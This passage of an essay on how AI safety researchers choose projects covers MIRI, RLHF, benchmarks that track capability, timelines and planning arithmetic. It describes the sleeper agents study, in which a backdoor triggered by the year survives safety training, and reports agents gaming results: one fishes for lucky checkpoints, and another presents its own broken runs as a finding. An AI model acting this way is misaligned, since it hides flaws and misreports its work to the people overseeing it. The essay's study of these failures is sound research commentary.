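The last two differ in the same way as "there exists" and "for all". A theory of the third kind helps only if companies use it to build AI, and they have instead built AI by training large neural networks. So although the programme began by reasoning backward from its goal, it left open one of the most important steps, which was how to get companies to use the theory.

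MIRI's negative verdict on its own research covered one project, which is narrower than people often assume. In 2017 it started a separate, mostly unpublished effort to find practical foundations for AI that didn't rely on the usual way of training neural networks. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

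*MIRI updates* reports that the Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue the older theoretical work independently. MIRI now concentrates on policy and public outreach. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee gave the personal opinion that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That influence is an achievement, but the team's goal was safer AI, and nobody has shown that the theory made any widely used system safer. It may still do so, since theory can take decades to become useful.

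### What human feedback became

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came into use at nearly every major AI company. People first compare pairs of answers, or pairs of short clips of a robot moving. Researchers then train a reward model to give each answer *A* a score *r*(*A*) that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers *A* to *B* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))), so equal scores give a 50 per cent chance and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Finally, researchers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

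Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to solve an alignment problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something nobody intended. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining one, using about 900 human comparisons of its behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a larger research programme along these lines to create agents that act as their users intend.

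In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT.

Supporters and critics can both cite this result. The models became better at doing what users asked, as intended, but this also made them far more valuable as products and drew money into the race to build more powerful ones. Ngo counts the development of ChatGPT among the ways alignment researchers sped up the technology they feared. Christiano argued in a 2023 post that RLHF had sped up AI only a little. He thought companies could have got much of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted human feedback before long anyway. If he is right, he and his colleagues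 deserve both less blame for the race and less credit for making models more obedient.

People also disagree about whether the method aligns models or just makes them agreeable, since it rewards whatever the raters approve of. Raters may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know". They also can't judge work they don't understand, which was one reason researchers went on to study scalable oversight.

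The developers had reasoned back from a real problem and largely solved the version they could test. Whether this made the world safer depended on what companies did with a more useful model, and a chain of reasoning that runs only from a training method to a well-behaved model leaves out that step.

### What the sleeper agents study settled

Perez names the sleeper agents study as backchained work. Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic started from a feared outcome, a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. They asked whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour if a model already had it. Either answer would have helped a company decide how far to rely on that training.

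"Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024, describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoor often survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but kept the backdoor.

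Other researchers could then use the models to test ways of detecting hidden flaws. A few months later, an Anthropic team found that a simple probe of the models' activations could detect almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The team warned that a flaw inserted on purpose might be easier to detect than one that arises on its own. Because the flaws were inserted on purpose, the original study also didn't show that ordinary training produces sleeper agents.

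This is probably the best of the three examples in favor of backchaining, because the researchers answered the question they started with and others built on the answer. But forward-chainers have had equally large successes, including Perez's model-written evaluations, so we can't tell from a handful of cases which approach works better.

### Testing a whole field for drift

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a high score on a safety benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare models, meant that a model was safer or just more capable.

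They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights, the capability scores are *Bw*. For the chat models they studied, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests.

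They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. On this measure, Spearman's correlation, 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no consistent relationship. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark near that level was hardly measuring anything separate. In every row below, a higher benchmark score is meant to indicate a safer model:

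| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
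| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

About half the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The negative figures at the bottom show that more capable models can be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

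Sometimes the problem lay in how researchers scored a test. Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident in all its answers and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if the Brier score, where lower is better, treats each answer as either right or wrong, the first model gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that rankings by Brier score almost matched rankings by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.20.

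"Safetywashing" blamed both ways of choosing research. Its example of backchaining was training models to match human preferences, which MT-Bench measures. Its example of working from the bottom up was making image classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures, and a benchmark for that had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. Yet the paper concluded that alignment theory in particular was a counterproductive guide to research. Its figures don't support singling out alignment theory, although they do support checking any benchmark before building a field around it.

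### Why the correlations don't prove drift

These correlations are what one would expect if researchers had gradually moved to problems that ordinary progress in AI would solve anyway, but they could have other causes. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Some dangers, such as misunderstanding an instruction, may really shrink as models improve. The correlations are also across different models, and a researcher who raises one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general ability may still have found something useful.

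The study's main limitation is that it mostly compares models at a single point in time, whereas drift is a change over time. The one exception is its history of research on image classifiers that can handle blurred or noisy pictures. Early researchers used measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later ones moved to measures that tracked capability more closely. That looks like real drift, although it is only one field.

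What a benchmark measures can also change as models grow, even if researchers keep working on the same problem. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more human misconceptions, but even larger models later did better. The same analysis run a few years earlier might have found the opposite correlation.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats the finding as a general weakness of standard safety tests. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the weakness for honesty. They asked each model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something false. A model that was wrong in both cases lost points for accuracy but not for honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (correlation −0.60). So researchers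 can measure a safety property separately from capability if they design the test to do so.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much such figures depend on the choice of models and scoring rule. They studied tests of AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. Scores on two of the safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but this disappeared when the team compared 18.

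Another fault of the official score for judging the records was that a program could do fairly well by always answering "unsafe". Such a program gets 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of records that are unsafe. With *p* at 0.527, that comes to 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues evaluated. Their measure of general knowledge included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Its creators had hoped it would support research on scalable oversight.

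### Weapons, the pill and medical grants

Other sciences have a longer record, and governments have paid people to study it. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight to find out whether its research spending had been worthwhile. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 weapons systems, such as the Polaris missile, and traced the advances that had made each one better than its predecessor. They found 710 advances and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the science had a military or commercial purpose. Two advances, or 0.3 per cent of the total, came from undirected research, which is done without a practical goal in mind.

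The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES. In 1968 TRACES reported on the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. It identified 341 key events, of which about 70 per cent were research with no practical mission, 20 per cent were mission-directed research, and 10 per cent were development.

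Much of the difference came from how far back each team looked. Project Hindsight mostly went back about 20 years, while TRACES went back 50 or more. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and about 90 per cent of it was complete ten years beforehand. Of the 341 events in TRACES, about 239 (70 per cent) were undirected research, and only about 24 of those fell in the last ten years. If all 102 other events had fallen in those years, a ten-year study would have put the share of undirected research at roughly 19 per cent. Some of the other events came earlier, so the figure would be a little higher.

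Nineteen per cent is still far more than 0.3 per cent, so the window explains only part of the difference. Project Hindsight looked for improvements on an earlier weapon, which left out any science that both the old and new weapons relied on. The two teams also chose very different inventions, and each sponsor got a result that favoured the kind of research it funded.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) avoided some of these problems by starting with the research instead of successful inventions. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, they followed more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10 per cent led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited. They found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely patents were to cite the resulting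 work.

This is better evidence because it includes unsuccessful grants. It gives little support to the view that a practical aim makes research much more useful, or much less. But a patent doesn't show that the research led to a cure, and applied research isn't the same as backchaining. Perez's quick experiments are often applied work that he reached by forward-chaining, while MIRI backchained from a practical goal to very abstract mathematics.

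### What is missing from the record

Nobody assigned these projects at random, so their outcomes may not reflect how researchers chose them. Anthropic's researchers have unusual talent, money and access to models, so the sleeper agents study might have succeeded no matter how they chose the topic. MIRI picked problems it expected to be hard, so a low rate of success is weak evidence about how well it chose them.

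Studies that begin with successes, such as Project Hindsight and TRACES, have a further weakness because they leave out failures. If most researchers forward-chain, most successes will come from forward-chaining, even if it works no better than backchaining. The same problem misleads people who copy the careers of a field's leaders. In AI safety, nobody knows how many projects of either kind people have started, because researchers don't write up most failures. MIRI's announcement and the DeepMind team's account of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders are exceptions, though outsiders can't examine most of the work that MIRI gave up on.

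A researcher who followed a hunch may also later justify the project by reasoning back from a catastrophe in the paper's introduction, and come to remember it that way. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Grant applications and papers are therefore poor evidence of how researchers chose their topics.

Funders could collect better data fairly cheaply. They could ask every applicant, including those they reject, to state before starting why they chose the project and what result would make them stop. Someone outside the project should keep the dated record. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but treated all their results as exploratory because nobody outside the team had timestamped the notes. The funders could then check every project after two, five and ten years, and ask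 reviewers who don't know how each one began to judge whether anyone had used the results.

A fellowship could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning half its fellows to write out the steps backward from the goal before choosing a project, and the other half to begin with a day of quick trials. If 10 per cent of projects in one group and 20 per cent in the other produced something that others used, about 200 fellows in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Enough people now finish technical fellowships each year for several programmes to run this experiment together.

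## What is scarce in the time left

Funders who started such an experiment today would wait at least two years for the first results, and some forecasters doubt that the field has two years. People choosing a project now have to judge for themselves whether the field has a greater shortage of good ideas or of people to carry them out. Perez suspected that this was his real disagreement with Wentworth. He noted that forward-chaining is controversial on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists write, and less so among people who work on language models. This may be because each group notices the shortage it meets in its own work.

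### Dividing the credit

Perez recommended a blog post on credit in research by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017). Dettmers had fallen out with his master's supervisor, who believed credit belonged to whoever published an idea first. Dettmers asked instead how to divide the credit for an idea's eventual effect.

He imagines a person who has thought of everything in deep learning but can't speak, write or code. This person has no effect on the world and so gets no credit. If a second person can explain the ideas to everyone and another can make them work, each of the three gets a third of the credit, because none of them achieves anything without the others. If there is one thinker but a thousand equally good explainers and a thousand equally good builders, each group still gets a third, but the thinker keeps a whole third while each explainer or builder gets 1/3000. With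 a thousand thinkers and one builder, the builder would get the large share.

A newcomer needs to know how much one more person would add. One formula that fits Dettmers's reasoning is *Y* = (*T* × *E* × *B*)^(1/3), where *Y* is total output and *T*, *E* and *B* are the numbers of thinkers, explainers and builders. Under this formula, a second thinker raises output by 26 per cent, whereas a builder who joins a thousand others raises it by about 0.03 per cent.

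Dettmers also considered a chain in which the thinker can explain the ideas to only one person, who can pass them on only to a populariser, who tells the world. He divided the credit using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. The person in the middle, who had no ideas of their own, got 43 per cent of the credit, the thinker 34 and the populariser 23. In alignment, the person in the middle might be someone who reads an obscure theorist and shows one good experimenter what to test.

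Forward-chaining makes sense if execution is scarce. There are then more plausible ideas than people to try them, so someone who picks one and tests it well this week does work that nobody else would have done soon. If ideas are scarce, another fast worker only gets through a poor list of ideas sooner, and someone has to find better ones. Wentworth does this by working back from the goal. Ngo prefers to follow curiosity, because the missing idea may be one that nobody can describe yet.

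Ideas and execution can be hard to separate. *Ideas not mattering is a psyop* argues that execution often depends on clever ideas about how to do the thing. In the 1980s, many economists were trying to explain growth from within the economy. The general idea was obvious, but Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for putting it into a model that worked. Similarly, when Perez spent a weekend getting language models to write evaluations, he already knew what he wanted and needed an idea about how to make it.

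The balance has probably shifted since Perez's 2024 interview. The spring 2026 hiring review found plenty of new researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. That favours people who can tell others what is worth doing, by Dettmers's arithmetic.

### How much planning is worth the time

Suppose a researcher has *H* months before the work stops mattering and produces one unit of useful work a month. If the researcher spends the first *p* months planning and is then *k* times as productive, the total is *k*(*H* − *p*), compared with *H* for starting at once. Planning is worth it if *k*(*H* − *p*) is greater than *H*, which means:

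*p* < *H*(1 − 1/*k*)

If planning makes later work 25 per cent more useful, *k* is 1.25 and the limit is a fifth of the time left. That is 7.2 months when *H* is 36 and 2.4 months when *H* is 12. The same formula applies to the month of reading that Perez saw many junior researchers do. To be worth the time, that month has to improve their later work by about 3 per cent if they have three years, 9 per cent if they have one year, and 20 per cent if they have six months.

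Planning up to the limit only breaks even, so the best amount is smaller. Suppose *k* = 1 + 0.5*p*/(*p* + 2), so that two months of planning make later work 25 per cent more useful and no amount makes it more than 50 per cent more useful. The researcher should then plan for about three months when *H* is 36 and one month when *H* is 12, and should start work at once when *H* is 4 or less.

Short timelines therefore favour forward-chaining if people agree on *k*, but Wentworth and Perez disagree about it. If most projects achieve almost nothing, a well-chosen one might be ten times as useful, and someone with 12 months could spend up to 10.8 of them looking for it and still achieve as much as by starting at once. Perez expects planning to help much less, because he thinks some of the available projects are already good.

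The model leaves out learning by doing. If *p* months of experiments would make later work *j* times as productive while also producing results, the limit falls to *H*(*k* − *j*)/(1 + *k* − *j*). With *k* at 1.25 and *j* at 1.15, the limit is 3.3 months out of 36, or 1.1 out of 12. If experiments teach the researcher as much as planning does, there is no reason to plan first.

It also treats every month as equally productive, which may soon be badly wrong. Suppose better AI tools make the researcher four times as productive after the first six months of a year. Without planning, the year's output is 6 + 24 = 30 units, and each early month spent planning gives up only one of them. With *k* at 1.25, the limit on planning time rises from 2.4 months to six.

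The model makes two other simplifications that matter for AI safety. It counts all output as good, although some safety work may speed up dangerous systems. A plan that avoids such work could be worth far more than 25 per cent. The model also treats *H* as fixed, although people who work on policy often try to lengthen it.

### How long the field has

Estimates of *H* moved in both directions during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines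 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

The large change in forecasts came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

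Their main reason was a study by METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

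People who read the same study disagree about the time left. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. With *k* at 1.25, the limit on planning is about five weeks if six months remain and about seven months if three years remain. Someone who thinks 12 and 36 months are equally likely can use the average of 24 months, which gives a limit of 4.8 months. But if only 12 months remain, planning for 4.8 months will reduce their output by a quarter.

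If the November forecast is right, the field has already passed the point when Wentworth planned to switch from theory to assembling the best available solution. The same reasoning can therefore favour theory under one forecast and immediate practical work under another.

### When AI runs the experiments

AI is also changing which kinds of work are scarce. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own laboratory, where AI agents completed without human help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what METR's result implies for Anthropic's researchers. She reasons that if the company is progressing twice as fast overall, AI may be making their labour about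 ten times as productive, because progress does not depend on labour alone.

This could make judgement more valuable. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so multiplying labour alone by ten multiplies progress by only about 3.2 (√10). Someone still has to decide which experiments get the computing power. Dettmers's arithmetic also suggests this, because when builders are plentiful, anyone who knows what to build gets a larger share.

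Tests of current models give this view some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

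Alternatively, being able to test more ideas could make careful choice less important. Suppose a careless researcher picks ideas that work 5 per cent of the time and tests 20, while a careful one picks ideas that work 20 per cent of the time but has time to test only five. Their chances of at least one success are 64 and 67 per cent. If AI lets each test ten times as many ideas, both are almost certain to have at least one success.

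That calculation assumes that the researchers recognise success. Of the careless researcher's 200 ideas, about ten are good. If a quick test passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones, it passes eight good ideas and 19 bad ones. Somebody then has to tell them apart, and AI agents may make this harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours each on the graphics processors used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better training method. Both reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. One described its purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

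The trials also cost money. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents run up bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. A few messages to a chatbot are still nearly free, but a junior researcher on a fellowship can't train hundreds of models to see what happens.

Which view is right probably depends on how easily people can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI is strongest on software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing some such projects that would take a person years or decades, but a 90 per cent chance only for projects that take a person hours or days. Researchers who follow what agents do well will drift towards work with quick, clear scores, which is the streetlighting that Wentworth fears. But if a backchainer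 has already found a problem whose solution is easy to check, agents can now do much of the remaining work.

For the moment, judgement looks scarcer than labour in safety research, but this could change quickly. The best models met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent in November, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their main model to match METR's estimate, it typically implied that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. This is in tension with Baig and colleagues' result, in which the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers much less often than human experts did. Taste in making models more capable may be easier to learn, because researchers can measure whether they succeeded.

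### Where one more person helps most

Ideas and people aren't equally scarce in every part of the field. In 2020 Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast its neglect in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. He didn't combine them, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a rough idea of where another person would add most:

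| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI systems and their makers | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
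| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Training several AIs together | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Interpretability falls from second place to joint fifth, although Critch's opinion of its helpfulness doesn't change. He expected companies to take it up because they would need it to develop products. Someone who began a six-year doctorate in 2020 because interpretability was neglected would be finishing about now, in a much more crowded field.

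With four years left until the forecast date, several of his predictions look good. He gave preference learning the lowest helpfulness score because he expected companies to use it mainly to make products people wanted, and thought that progress in alignment would hasten the release of powerful systems. Two years after he wrote this, OpenAI used preference learning to make InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Interpretability now has teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind's team has complained that one technique received more work than it deserved. Agent foundations may be even more neglected than he forecast, since he credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress in the area and MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization in 2024.

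Accountability is harder to judge. In 2020 Critch complained that technology companies were black boxes, whereas drug companies had to accept outside audits. METR's study of Anthropic is a step towards such audits, but Anthropic could decide what METR published. A fair check of most other areas would need counts of researchers or papers.

The products are a limited guide to action because an area may be neglected for being hopeless, and because Critch's helpfulness scores assumed plenty of time. He favoured work that would help companies meet demands that governments and the public might make over the next 10 to 30 years. He reasoned that a company can't easily call a rule impossible once researchers have shown how to follow it. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, much of that work will come too late unless the demands also come early.

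### Finding out what is missing

One way to test Perez's diagnosis is to compare the date an idea first appeared with the date someone carried it out, as did a project recalled in *why do modern people ask small questions*. A short gap suggests that people were waiting for the idea. Perez's model-written evaluations fit that pattern, since they took a weekend, while training on human feedback took about five years to get from a simulated backflip to InstructGPT. A long gap doesn't necessarily mean that the idea needed more people to do the work, though, because they may have been waiting for better models.

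A more direct test could build on Owen and Bye's experiment, in which agents tried to match a method that human researchers had already found. Of the two agents that hadn't seen the method, the better one achieved 15 per cent of the human improvement after Epoch adjusted for how much its solution slowed training. Newer models that probably knew the method still fell short, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. Someone could repeat the experiment with unpublished safety papers, giving one group of junior researchers or agents only the problem and another group the central idea as well. Ideas would be the bottleneck if the second group did far better, and execution would be if both groups did badly.

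Neither test shows whether the field's existing ideas are good, which Wentworth doubts. To find out, a funder could choose 50 published proposals that nobody has tried, pay people to carry them out with AI help, and ask reviewers from both camps whether the results would change what they or an AI company did. Wentworth would presumably expect almost none of the results to matter, while Perez would presumably expect several to. A handful of people could do this in a few months while everyone else carried on working, so it would be feasible even if the field had only a year left.
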